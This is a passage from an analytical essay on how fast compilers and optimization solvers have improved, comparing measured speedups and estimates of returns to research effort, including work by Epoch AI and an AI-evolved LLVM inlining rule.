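Each step makes the next one easier but carries a risk. Inlining a function in many places makes the program larger and can slow instruction fetching. Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Magellan*, note that choosing the best set of calls to inline is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case and compilers rely on rules of thumb. Vectorization gives wrong answers if the arrays overlap in memory. If the first slot of a were also the second slot of b, each result would become the next input, and the program could not process four prices at once. The compiler has to either prove that the arrays don't overlap or add a check.

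The order of the optimization steps also matters. *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* (Lopes and Regehr, 2018) explains that optimizations enable and block one another in ways that are hard to predict. Compiler developers therefore settle on a sequence that works well for most programs and does not take too long to run.

### A factor of four in 36 years

Todd Proebsting estimated the total speedup from compiler optimization without timing any old compilers. He used the ratio of benchmark programs' running times with optimization switched off to their running times with it switched on. In his argument, which the blog post *Yannis' Law and Proebsting's law* (2005) quotes, he assumed that this ratio was about 4 and that the research had gone on for about 36 years. That is one doubling every 18 years, or about 4 percent a year, at a time when hardware was gaining 60 percent a year. Proebsting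 suggested that researchers might do better to work on programmers' productivity.

The law was partly a joke. Scott points out that Proebsting chose the numbers 4 and 36 to get a doubling time of 18 years, to mimic the 18 months of Moore's law. Scott measured the ratio of optimized to unoptimized speed on a 600 MHz Alpha workstation, using the 1995 SPEC benchmarks. He used the manufacturer's best published scores for the optimized programs and compiled the unoptimized ones himself.

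Optimization sped up the eight integer programs, which include a compiler and a file compressor, by factors of 2.4 to 5.0, with a mean of 3.3. For nine scientific programs that mostly do floating-point arithmetic, the factors ranged from 3.5 to 17.3, with a mean of 8.1. Two programs with factors of about 17 raise that mean. The geometric means are 3.2 for the integer programs and 6.9 for the floating-point ones. If research began in 1955, as Scott assumes, speed doubled every 27 years for the integer programs and every 16 years for the floating-point ones. The floating-point figure is less reliable because Scott compiled the unoptimized versions with a different compiler, GNU Fortran, so some of the speedup may reflect the difference between compilers.

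Lopes and Regehr reject the method because "unoptimized" has no objective meaning. With optimization off, Scott's C compiler still tidied up short runs of instructions and selected efficient instructions. The ratio therefore leaves out any gains from research that compilers now apply by default. A more recent measurement also shows that the ratio is a poor measure of progress. *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems* (2025) reports that full optimization in clang, a widely used C compiler, reduced the average processor cycles of 28 SPEC programs from 2017 by a factor of only 2.44. By Proebsting's method, that would be one doubling every 54 years since 1955. Compilers did not get worse after Scott's test; the results differ because the programs, averages and unoptimized baselines differ.

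A single ratio also can't show when the gains came, and most seem to have come early. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness and only a handful of textbook optimizations. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) reports that in tests, CompCert's code ran more than twice as fast as unoptimized code from the GNU compiler GCC, and only 12 percent slower than GCC's code at the usual optimization level. If a few old techniques account for most of the ratio, an average over several decades overstates recent progress.

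### Old compilers against new ones

A better test is to compare an old compiler with a new one on the same machine, as the solver studies did with solvers. Lopes and Regehr note that this is easy over a few years but difficult over longer periods, because every compiler in the test has to support the same machine and benchmarks. They suspect that even 4 percent a year is too high an estimate of the speedup from compiler improvements.

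Vladimir Makarow used one computer to time code compiled by nine GCC releases from 2003 to 2010. The blog post *Peak memory transfer rate is best SPECint performance predictor* fits a trend to his results. Integer programs got 0.6 percent faster per release as 32-bit code and 1.4 percent faster as 64-bit code, and there was roughly one release a year. Each program ran only once, and GCC's developers had probably already tuned the compiler to these benchmarks.

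*Collective Mind, Part II* (2015) compares GCC releases from 2006 and 2014 on a neural network program and finds a gain of 4 percent. An old version of another compiler, PathScale, beat the 2014 release.

In a blog post also called *On Proebsting's Law*, Kapoulkine (2022) compared two versions of LLVM, the compiler project that includes clang, by using each to compile his own library for processing 3D models. The versions were LLVM 2.7, from 2010, and LLVM 11, from 2020. Proebsting's law predicts a speedup of 1.5 over that decade. Across the twelve algorithms he timed at the standard optimization level, the geometric mean speedup was 1.13, and two algorithms became slower. LLVM 11 took 2.2 times as long to compile the library.

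The latest of these tests, in the L-systems study, compared six GCC versions, from 5 to 14, on one large synthetic program. Over nine years of releases, the program's running time fell by 27 percent at the highest optimization level, while compilation took 42 percent longer.

Racket, a dialect of Lisp, is the exception. *Racket performance improvement over 17 years* (2021) reports that a program that draws the Mandelbrot set took 18.6 seconds with the January 2004 version and 1.2 seconds with the February 2021 version.

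| Comparison | Test programs | Speedup | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized with unoptimized, 1955–2000 | 8 integer programs | 3.2 | 27 years |
| Optimized with unoptimized, 1955–2000 | 9 floating-point programs | 6.9 | 16 years |
| GCC 3.2 to 4.5, 2003–2010 | 12 integer programs, 32-bit | 0.6 percent per release | Over 100 years |
| GCC 4.0 to 4.5, to 2010 | 12 integer programs, 64-bit | 1.4 percent per release | About 50 years |
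| GCC 4.1 to 4.9, 2006–2014 | 1 neural network program | 1.04 | About 140 years |
| LLVM 2.7 to 11, 2010–2020 | 12 algorithms from one library | 1.13 | 59 years |
| GCC 5 to 14, nine years | 1 synthetic program | 1.37 | 20 years |
| Racket, 2004–2021 | 1 program | 15.7 | 4.3 years |

Proebsting's figure therefore looks optimistic for mature C compilers. Only the latest GCC test comes close to it, and that test used a single program generated from a grammar. Three of the tests used only one program each, so the wide range of doubling times is unsurprising.

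The tests of C compilers probably understate progress somewhat. Kapoulkine had already tuned his library by hand, which left the compiler less to improve. The tests also used standard settings, which omit some of the more powerful techniques. Profile-guided optimization, for example, recompiles a program using a record of which parts run most often. In the L-systems study, it often made synthetic programs twice as fast when later runs resembled the recorded one, but it slowed one program when they did not.

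The Racket result is more like the early history of CPLEX. Racket's developers replaced nearly the whole implementation and adopted the compiler from Chez Scheme, another Lisp system. Much of the 15.7-fold gain may be Racket catching up with techniques that faster languages already used. A version of the program written with newer language features ran 72 times as fast as the 2004 original, and a parallel version ran 149 times as fast. Tests that only recompile old source code don't measure the gains from rewriting programs in these ways.

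### Why the gains are small

A compiler has to preserve a program's exact behavior, even where the programmer would not mind a small change. Computers round floating-point numbers, so the order of additions can affect the result. In standard double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) gives 1. A compiler could add up a long list faster by keeping four running totals and combining them at the end, but this can change the last digits of the result, so it may do this only if the programmer has explicitly allowed it.

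The compiler also works only from the code, which gives few clues about its purpose. The Shape of Code blog, which published the analysis of GCC releases, reported a test of 27 ways to write a small calculation that triples an odd number and adds one, or doubles an even number. GCC and LLVM releases from around 2011 each produced four different instruction sequences for the 27 equivalent versions. If compilers miss equivalences this simple, they are unlikely to detect that a program needs a different algorithm.

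Compile time limits how hard a compiler can search. In *llvm and clang are getting slower*, a discussion among LLVM's developers, one participant cites a rule of thumb for the standard optimization level: an optimization that makes a benchmark compile 5 percent more slowly should also make it run 5 percent faster. Kapoulkine's 13 percent speedup fell far short of that standard because compile time more than doubled, whereas the later GCC versions roughly met it. In *LLVM compile-time regression tracking?*, Popov (2020) described it as normal for each LLVM release to compile 2 to 3 percent more slowly than the last. The developers later reversed the trend, and *If LLVM is so slow is anything being done about it?* reports that compiling optimized builds became about 20 percent faster over three years.

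When a reader of Regehr's blog asked how much faster programs would run if compilers had ten times as long, he replied that nobody really knows. Experiments with longer searches suggest gains of tens of percent. The neural network program that gained 4 percent from eight years of GCC releases gained 27 percent when researchers tried at least 100 combinations of settings on the old version. *Beyond the Phase Ordering Problem* (2024) looked for the best possible result of a compiler's optimizations, whatever their order. On selected source files, the largest speedups were over 20 percent compared with LLVM and over 30 percent compared with GCC. These gains are larger than those from a decade of new releases in some of the tests, but a user can get them only once.

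Finally, many optimizations help only a few programs. Loop vectorization speeds up numerical code and does little or nothing for most other software. LLVM's collection of small rewriting rules had reached 30,000 lines of code by 2018. A typical rule replaces (not a) and (not b) with not (a or b), which saves one operation wherever the pattern occurs. Lopes and Regehr show that such rules can also add operations. LLVM rewrites (−a) + (−b) as −(a + b), which normally saves an operation, but if the program also needs −a and −b elsewhere, the rewritten code has four operations instead of three. Compiler teams also spend much of their time on bugs, new languages, new processors and security flaws.

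The main limits on compilers seem to be that they must preserve a program's exact behavior and that they don't know what the programmer intended. Limits on compile time would explain a shortfall of perhaps 30 percent, but programmers who rewrite their code by hand can gain factors of ten or more.

### What a small gain is worth

According to Scott, William Pugh replied to Proebsting that nobody will give up a speedup of 3.3 when it is available. Pugh also argued that optimization makes programmers more productive, because it lets them use convenient high-level languages without losing speed. The L-systems study gives an idea of how much speed can be lost without optimization. A program written in the language V ran for about 3,200 seconds when compiled with V's own compiler, which does little optimization. The same program ran for 270 seconds when V translated it into C and clang compiled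 that with full optimization.

This is a good answer to the suggestion that compiler research is pointless, but it doesn't change the measured rate. It means that part of the benefit was easier programming, which doesn't show up in running times. The blog post *moores law of code optimization* (2015) adds that some compiler techniques eventually moved into hardware, where they count as progress in processors.

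Small percentages also add up when many machines run the same code. A 1 percent speedup across 100,000 servers is equivalent to adding 1,000 servers, and users get it by recompiling. Compiler gains also compare better with hardware gains than they used to, because processors no longer speed up by anything like 60 percent a year.

### What rewriting can gain

Leiserson and colleagues (2020), in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, argue that better software will have to provide much of the speed that shrinking transistors used to deliver. Their best-known example is matrix multiplication. Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, lecture slides by one of the co-authors, gives these times for multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns:

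| Version | Time | Speedup over previous version | Source of the speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 s | – | – |
| Java | 2,387 s | 8.8 | Change of language |
| C | 1,156 s | 2.1 | Change of language |
| Two loops swapped | 178 s | 6.5 | Programmer |
| Compiler optimization switched on | 54.6 s | 3.3 | Compiler |
| Loops run in parallel | 3.04 s | 18 | Programmer |
| Matrices divided into blocks | 1.30 s | 2.3 | Programmer |
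| Compiler vectorization | 0.70 s | 1.9 | Compiler |
| Vector instructions written by hand | 0.39 s | 1.8 | Programmer |

The last version is about 53,000 times as fast as the first and almost 3,000 times as fast as the C version. Of the speedup over the C version, the compiler's two steps contributed a factor of about 6 and the programmer's four steps a factor of about 490. Even without the factor of 18 from running the loops in parallel, the programmer's rewriting gained a factor of about 27.

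Swapping the loops needs no new mathematics. C stores a matrix row by row, and the obvious program runs down the columns of the second matrix, so each step jumps 4,096 numbers ahead in memory. After the swap, the innermost loop reads neighbouring numbers. Each sum still adds the same products in the same order, so the results are identical and a compiler that must preserve exact results could still make the change. It would have to establish that the matrices don't overlap and predict that the swap would make the program faster. Algorithmica's *Matrix Multiplication* shows that even with GCC's most aggressive settings, the obvious loops still took about five processor cycles per multiplication, although a modern core can perform several multiplications per cycle.

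Schardl later repeated the last steps on a machine with 48 cores. Compiler vectorization made the block version 1.3 times as fast, while vectorizing it by hand made it 21 times as fast. The hand-written code keeps a small block of the result in registers and adds to it there. In a simplified case with 16 results, this takes 88 reads and writes, compared with 208 for the compiler's version. On 48 cores, the hand-written code ran in 0.052 seconds and Intel's library in 0.061, though the library was faster on 24 cores.

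Even experts can't always predict which code will be fast. Schardl also tried a version that reads from the processor's cache half as often, and it took 0.063 seconds instead of 0.052. This version rearranges numbers within registers, which only one of that processor's execution units can do. A compiler has to make such predictions for every loop and every processor model, with very little time for each.

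Matrix multiplication is an extreme case, because most programs have no single loop that takes up nearly all the time. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) warns that Python is completely unsuited to the problem and that the comparison therefore exaggerates the gains. Leiserson and colleagues themselves expect the gains from software to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns. Programmers also have to rewrite each program separately, whereas one improvement to a compiler reaches every program it compiles.

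### Kernels and compiler rules written by AI

Language models could greatly reduce the work of rewriting code. Much of the research so far concerns kernels, the routines that GPUs run for operations such as matrix multiplication. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of language models in compilation, explains that researchers usually score a generated kernel by its speedup over the "eager" mode of PyTorch, the most widely used machine learning library. Eager mode runs each operation separately.

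Eager mode is a weak baseline. To compute a × b + c for large arrays, it reads a and b, writes the product to memory, reads it back together with c, and writes the result. This moves six arrays through memory. A kernel that does both operations in one pass moves four, so it can be 1.5 times as fast if memory is the bottleneck. Compilers for machine learning, including PyTorch's own, already combine operations this way. A speedup over eager mode therefore doesn't show that a language model found anything a compiler would miss.

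Other systems choose the sequence of optimizations for an existing compiler, aiming to produce smaller code than LLVM's own setting for minimizing size. The survey lists reductions of 7.3 and 8.5 percent, and *GRACE* (2025) reports an average of 10.3 percent on LLVM 18. According to the survey, the datasets and compiler versions differ too much for a direct comparison. These figures measure code size, and smaller code is not necessarily faster.

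*Magellan* uses a language model to rewrite the compiler's rules. It builds on AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes changes to a program and an evolutionary search keeps the best. Chen and colleagues applied it to LLVM's rule for choosing which function calls to inline. The model writes the rule in C++, and a separate tuning program sets its numerical thresholds. The system then rebuilds the compiler, compiles a large application and measures the result. LLVM separately checks whether inlining a call is legal, so a bad rule can waste space or time but cannot make a program incorrect.

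The first goal was smaller code. Starting from a rule that never inlines anything, the system took a day and a half to produce a rule that made an internal Google search application 5.2 percent smaller than LLVM's standard rule did. With thresholds tuned separately, it passed 5 percent in about five hours. LLVM's standard approach to saving space is to inline less. The new rule instead inlines functions that the program calls only once, because the compiler can then delete the original copy. It has 143 lines of code, compared with 2,115 for the human-written rule, which also has to handle speed.

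On more than ten other Google programs, the evolved rule reduced size by 8.8 percent on average, compared with 8.5 percent for a neural network that Google had trained for the same decision about two years earlier. The neural network had therefore already achieved nearly all of this gain, and the language model mainly expressed it as short, readable code. In register allocation, the evolved rule only matched the human-designed one.

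Speed was harder to improve than size. Chen and colleagues measured how fast clang ran when they compiled it with each candidate rule, which is noisier and takes more computation than measuring size. The comparison was demanding because both the standard and the evolved rules worked with profile-guided optimization and the highest optimization level. Gemini 2.5 Pro, starting from scratch, stalled after 60 rounds with a rule that left clang 2.4 percent slower than LLVM's rule did. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did not beat LLVM's rule in 100 rounds, which took about a week. It succeeded only when the researchers let it start from the older model's best rule.

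## Research effort and whether returns to it fell

LP solvers sped up much more slowly after 2004 than before. Improvements may have become harder to find, or fewer people may have been looking for them. Telling these explanations apart requires a measure of research effort and a model of how effort produces speedups.

### The Jones law of motion

Most estimates use a formula that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe the productivity of a whole economy:

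(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

Here A is efficiency, which for a solver means its speed on fixed hardware, and I is research effort. The left-hand side is the growth rate of A, and θ scales that rate.

The exponent λ describes how the growth rate responds to more effort at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they progress only 1.41 times as fast, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as the field advances. If β is 0, a fixed group of researchers can keep doubling the software's speed at regular intervals. If β is 0.5, each doubling takes the same group 1.41 times as long as the last.

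When effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, A^β has to grow exactly as fast as I^λ. With g_A and g_I for the two growth rates, this means that β g_A = λ g_I, or

r = λ/β = g_A / g_I

The ratio r measures the returns to research effort, the long-run percentage gain in efficiency associated with each one percent increase in effort. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so doubling every two years is a growth rate of ln(2)/2, or about 35 percent a year.

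Ideas can get harder to find while r stays well above 1. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.5, so r is 2, and the number of researchers doubles every ten years. Speed then quadruples every ten years. Each researcher contributes half as much to the growth rate at the end of the decade as at the start, because 4^(−0.5) is 0.5, but there are twice as many researchers, so the growth rate stays constant. The threshold of 1 attracts attention mainly because, in simple models, it determines whether AI systems that did all the research on their own software would make ever faster progress.

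### Progress per researcher in chips

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers. It calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing spending on research and development by the wages of highly educated workers. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. That pace held from 1971 to 2014 while research effort rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year.

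Returns to chip research were high, and research productivity fell quickly because effort grew quickly. Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1, partly because less talented recruits earn less and so count for less in their measure of effort. Dividing the 7 percent annual fall in research productivity by the 35 percent growth in transistors gives a β of 0.2, so r is 5. For the US economy as a whole, they find a β of 3.4, which makes r about 0.3.

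In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) criticize both parts of the calculation. They object that the definition of an idea is arbitrary. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage, research productivity in chips rose 64,000-fold. This is a fair criticism of the title of Bloom et al.'s paper, but it weakens the model less. A β of 0 means that each researcher adds a constant percentage, and a β of 1 means that each adds a constant amount. The estimate of 0.2 lies between the two, so it is compatible with both of the critics' calculations. Percentages are also the natural unit for solvers, because users care how many times faster the new version is.

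Their criticism of the inputs is more serious. Bloom and colleagues themselves report that the rise in effort could be from 8-fold to 352-fold, depending on which firms and which research they include. For example, semiconductors made up 75 percent of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8 percent in 2010, so a large part of its later research may have been unrelated to Moore's law. With steady growth in transistors, an 8-fold rise in effort gives an r of about 7, and a 352-fold rise gives 2.6.

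Guzey and colleagues start from an 8-fold rise in research effort since 1971. They halve it to exclude research on semiconductor products other than processors, divide it by four because talented people left for software, and halve it again because the firms became older and slower. The result is half the effort of 1971. They call this a hypothetical exercise and think it extremely unlikely that effort stayed constant. In their reply, Bloom and colleagues asked whether anyone really believes that as many researchers of equal quality worked on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005. The reply establishes that effort rose but not by how much, and r depends on the size of the rise.

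Talent could matter in other fields too. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that the average ability of researchers fell substantially as the research sector expanded. They attribute a large part of the measured fall in research productivity to this change, which they expect to be temporary. If they are right, the raw figures understate long-run returns to research.

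Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalysed the US data in *Estimating Idea Production*. Research effort and productivity both rose so smoothly that 67 years of data are only about as informative for separating λ from β as three independent observations. They could not reject the hypothesis that λ is zero, which would mean that this measure of effort has no effect on progress. Solver researchers have far less data.

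### One growth rate per field

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for LP, SAT solvers, computer vision and reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error). They used a single average growth rate for each. For LP, they used the ninefold speedup that Koch and colleagues measured over about 20 years. For SAT solvers, they assumed a doubling time of two years.

They measured effort by counting how many different people wrote papers on each subject in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. Their results imply that the number of authors grew by about 8.3 percent a year for SAT and 7.3 percent for LP. At those rates, there were 5.7 times as many SAT authors in 2018 as in 1997, and 4.3 times as many LP authors in 2018 as in 1998.

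The naive method divides the growth in efficiency by the growth in effort. Erdil and colleagues preferred a Bayesian analysis, which starts with a probability distribution for each unknown, called a prior, and updates it with the data. Their priors for λ and β both had a median of 1 and a 90 percent interval from 0.08 to 12.7. The implied prior for r had a median of 1 and an interval from 0.027 to 37.5, so it constrained r very little. The model also allows for random fluctuations in progress.

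| Field | Doubling time | Naive r | Median r | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |

In its summary, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the three researchers' institute, Epoch AI, notes that all four medians exceed 1 but calls this statistically insignificant. That is wrong for SAT, where the interval excludes 1. SAT is therefore the only one of the four fields where the analysis, taken at face value, gives good evidence that r is above 1.

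The estimate of λ is one reason for doubt. Its median for SAT is 2.1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than four times as fast. Collaboration might have that effect in a tiny field, but researchers duplicating each other's work should normally push λ below 1. Erdil and colleagues themselves cite a survey of earlier estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers. Their prior allowed high values of λ, and a single growth rate could not rule them out.

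The priors matter for LP as well. Erdil and colleagues warn that the typical pace they chose makes the analysis attribute slow progress partly to diminishing returns, which may help explain why the LP median is well below the naive estimate. They also could not test whether the Jones law fits, because they had only one observation per field.

### SAT progress without Moore's law

Erdil and colleagues derived the two-year doubling time for SAT solvers, which nobody measured, from a sentence in the abstract of the Time Leap Challenge. In that sentence, Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms had at least as much impact as hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined this conclusion with Moore's law, using a two-year doubling time for hardware. Over the 21 years they consider, that amounts to an algorithmic speedup of about 1,450 times.

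Moore's law is a poor guide to hardware speedup for solvers because it describes transistor counts, and a solver running on one core cannot use most of the added transistors. Koch and colleagues measured a hardware speedup of only about 20 for LP codes over a similar span. If hardware sped up by a factor of 20 in 20 years and SAT algorithms gained as much, algorithmic efficiency doubled every 4.6 years. It then grew by 15 percent a year instead of 35, and the naive estimate of r falls from 4.2 to 1.8.

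This figure is rough too. Koch and colleagues did not time SAT solvers, and their machines differed from those in the Time Leap Challenge. A hardware speedup of 40 would raise r to 2.2. The algorithmic gain could also be larger, given the phrase "at least as much" and the wrong answers that Biere and colleagues found among the old solvers. But the original estimate requires a speedup of about 1,000 over 20 years, and the experiment only counted solved problems, so an r of roughly 2 is a more reasonable reading of the experiment.

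The SAT estimate would probably also lose its statistical significance if corrected to 1.8. It would be only slightly higher than the naive estimates for the three other fields, which range from 1.45 to 1.66 and all have intervals that include 1.

### Stockfish, with daily data

Erdil and colleagues had much better data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers regularly estimate how much each version has gained in Elo, a rating of playing strength, and they know how much strength a given amount of extra computing time adds. The researchers used this to convert Elo gains into equivalent increases in computing time, counting a gain of 99 points as a doubling of efficiency. They obtained 255 measurements over about a decade. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out proposed changes.

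With so many observations, they could fit λ and β separately:

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| β | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| r | 0.83 | 0.15 |

The naive method gives an r of 2.4, about three times the fitted value, because efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent.

The gap arises because the naive method assumes that the field has settled into steady growth. Under the Jones law, A^β rises in line with accumulated effort, which grows quickly in a young project. In the extreme case, a team of constant size still makes progress, but its effort does not grow, so the naive r is infinite. The fitted values imply that, in the long run, 23 percent more tests each year would make Stockfish only about 19 percent more efficient each year. Most of its 55 percent was therefore a temporary benefit of starting from a low base.

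The evidence that tests affect progress is statistically significant (p = 0.004) but not overwhelming. When the researchers fitted the model to the first 80 percent of the data, including tests only slightly improved its predictions of the rest. Developers may also run more tests when a line of work looks promising, in which case progress also causes effort. Efficiency jumped in 2020, when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a small neural network. Such jumps are rare even in simulations of a model designed to allow for them.

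Epoch AI gives the Stockfish estimate of 0.83 the most weight because its data are the best, and describes it as weak evidence against r being above 1. The evidence is weak because 0.83 is little more than one standard error below 1. The comparison with SAT and LP also mixes two kinds of effort. For Stockfish, effort means computation for testing, while for the solvers it means people who write papers.

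### Two periods of linear programming

The LP estimate depends heavily on the years chosen. Bixby's 3,300-fold speedup from 1988 to 2004 is growth of 51 percent a year. Assuming the number of authors also grew by 7.3 percent a year in that period, the naive r is 7.0 instead of 1.5. Reducing the speedup to 300-fold, to allow for better codes that already existed on mainframes, still gives an r of 4.9. For the full 3,300-fold speedup to give an r of 1.5, the number of authors would have had to grow more than 200-fold in 16 years.

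It is tempting to conclude that r fell from 7 to 1.5. But r is a constant in the Jones law, and one value can fit both periods, because efficiency grows faster than its long-run rate when little effort has accumulated. Between a starting date 0 and two later dates, the law implies that

(A₂^β − A₀^β) / (A₁^β − A₀^β) = E₂ / E₁

where E₁ and E₂ are the total effort, with each year's effort raised to the power λ, from date 0 to each later date. Given λ and a record of effort, this equation determines β.

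Koch and colleagues cite Bixby's finding that algorithms made LP solvers about 1,000 times as fast from 1987 to 2001, and they found a further ninefold speedup by 2020, for a total of about 9,000. If the number of authors grew by 7.3 percent a year throughout, total effort by 2020 was 5.7 times the total by 2001. The equation then gives a β of 0.79, so r is 1.3 if λ is 1. The naive method of dividing the growth rates over the whole period gives an r of 3.8, which is again too high by a factor of about three.

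Other assumptions about effort give these results:

| Research effort, 1987–2020 | λ | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| Grew by 7.3 percent a year | 1 | 0.79 | 1.3 |
| Grew by 7.3 percent a year | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Grew as fast as hardware | 1 | 1.87 | 0.54 |

The third row uses a λ close to the Stockfish estimate. In the last row, effort is the computation used for testing. Developers judge a change by running the solver on many problems, and a team that kept the same number of computers could run 1,000 times as many tests in 2001 as in 1987, and 20 times as many in 2020 as in 2001. These figures somewhat overstate the growth because the test problems also became larger.

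If the first CPLEX was 11 times slower than the best code of its day, r in the first row rises to 3.1 and the other rows hardly change. The two speedups were measured on different test problems and by different methods of comparison, so the second digit of any of these numbers means little.

Even so, β is well above zero in every row, including the one with constant effort, so LP improvements did become harder to find. This conclusion would be wrong only if effort fell by about two-thirds or more after 2001, and the record contains no evidence of such a fall. But whether r is above 1 depends on λ and on what counts as effort.

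### Authors, developers or computation

The number of authors is a poor measure of the research effort behind commercial solvers. A paper that uses LP to plan hospital shifts may count as much as one that speeds up the dual simplex method, while a developer at Gurobi who publishes nothing doesn't count at all. Estimated returns also depend heavily on whose work is included. One could credit the tenfold gain of CPLEX 6.5 to two developers working briefly or to the hundreds of researchers who had published the underlying theory over decades, and the estimated return to effort would be very different in each case.

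Effort could also be measured by the size of the teams that write solvers, but there seems to be no published series of how many people developed CPLEX, Gurobi or Xpress over the years. Erdil and colleagues note that when a field is new, a narrow measure of effort can grow much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. CPLEX began with one professor's classroom code, so commercial teams probably grew very fast in percentage terms in the early years. If so, measuring effort by team size would reduce the high estimates of r for the period before 2004.

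Work in one field also helps others. Counting only MIP researchers, for example, leaves out work on LP methods and can overstate r. Counting everyone in a broad field when only a few work on speed is the opposite error.

The estimates published since 2024 concern machine learning, and there seem to be no new ones for solvers or compilers. They show the same sensitivity, though. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI estimated r for language models in two ways. With the number of papers as the measure of effort, the central estimate was above 1. The second method used OpenAI's staff and its spending on computation:

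r = g_A / (ε g_K + (1 − ε) g_L)

Here g_K is the growth of computation, g_L is the growth of staff, and ε is the weight of computation. They set ε at 0.67, based on computation's estimated share of research spending. With logarithmic growth rates of 1.1 for efficiency, 1.3 for computation and 0.85 for staff, r is 0.96. This measure leaves out academic research, whose inputs probably grew more slowly, so the true value of r may be higher.

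It is hard to establish how research computation and labour combine, even with data on both. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected such data for four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily one input can replace the other. The two versions of their model gave conflicting results.

For solvers, a better measure of research effort would combine the number of developers with the computation they use for testing. Stockfish's public test log is a good model, and SAT researchers could produce something similar because much of their code is public. Counting authors is defensible when there is no better data, but an r calculated from that count depends as much on how fast an academic literature grew alongside a commercial product as on how productive the research was.

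### Which fields slowed down

LP has the clearest slowdown. Its growth rate fell by a factor of three to five after the early 2000s, depending on the baseline, while the number of authors kept rising, so progress per author fell even more. GPU methods have since revived progress on very large problems, which a formula with a constant β does not predict. Bloom and colleagues found a similar irregularity in cancer research, where the years of life saved per publication rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then fell.

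Progress in MIP also slowed, but part of its earlier pace came from the backlog of old theory, so the slowdown alone does not show that new ideas became harder to find. The 50-fold speedup from 2001 to 2020 is growth of 20 percent a year. If effort grew as fast as the number of LP authors, the naive r would be 2.7. The Stockfish and LP results suggest that this estimate could be too high by a factor of three, in which case r would be below 1.

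For SAT solvers, nobody has shown that progress slowed or ruled it out, because the available results count solved problems instead of measuring speed. Estimating β would require data on algorithmic speedups for at least two successive periods. The SAT Museum's solvers and log files could probably provide that data.

For compilers, most of the gains seem to have come early, which would fit a high β. But there are no usable data on effort, and counting developers would be misleading because much of their work has nothing to do with speed. In the tests, compiled programs got faster by 1.2 percent a year with LLVM from 2010 to 2020 and by 3.5 percent a year over nine years of GCC releases. If effort to make compiled programs faster grew by 7.3 percent a year, like the number of LP authors, the naive r is between 0.2 and 0.5. If it grew by 1 percent a year, r is between 1.2 and 3.5.

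## Why the gains differed so much between fields

Measured doubling times range from about a year for the early LP and MIP solvers to 59 years for one compiler. SAT is hard to place in this range because its researchers mostly count solved problems. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) does give a rough speed, though, by comparing the best times on 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two successive SAT competitions, two years apart. The later solvers needed 35 percent less time on average, a speedup of about 1.5 times.

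| Field | Period | Speedup | Doubling time | Baseline | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 1.4 years | First CPLEX | Better codes already existed on mainframes |
| LP | 2001–2020 | 9 | 6.3 years | Best of three mature solvers | Choice of problems favours the new solvers |
| MIP | 1991–2007 | 68 to 29,000 | 1.1 to 2.6 years | First CPLEX with MIP | First version left most problems unsolved |
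| MIP | 2001–2020 | 50 | 3.5 years | Best of two mature solvers | Omits problems that only new solvers could solve |
| SAT | 2007–2011 | 1.5 every two years | 3.2 years | Fastest entrant two years earlier | Short period, newer machine in 2011 |
| Compilers | 2010–2020 | 1.13 | 59 years | LLVM 2.7 | One library, already tuned by hand |
| Compilers | Nine years of releases | 1.37 | 20 years | GCC 5 | One synthetic program |

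The weaknesses in the last column are too small to explain the gap between solvers and compilers. LLVM would have needed a speedup of 3.0 over the decade, instead of 1.13, to match even the slower LP rate. Five explanations for the differences are plausible, but none fits every field.

### Waste in the first programs

A field that starts with slow programs can gain a lot by fixing them. LP did this at least twice. In the early 1950s, Dantzig and a colleague at the RAND Corporation first implemented the simplex method on a punched-card calculator. That version computed a full matrix inverse at every step, and Bixby reports that Dantzig was appalled by the result. A more efficient way of representing the inverse saved the project. The first CPLEX may also have been about 11 times slower than the best code of its day, so part of its later speedup may only have brought it level with code that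 already existed.

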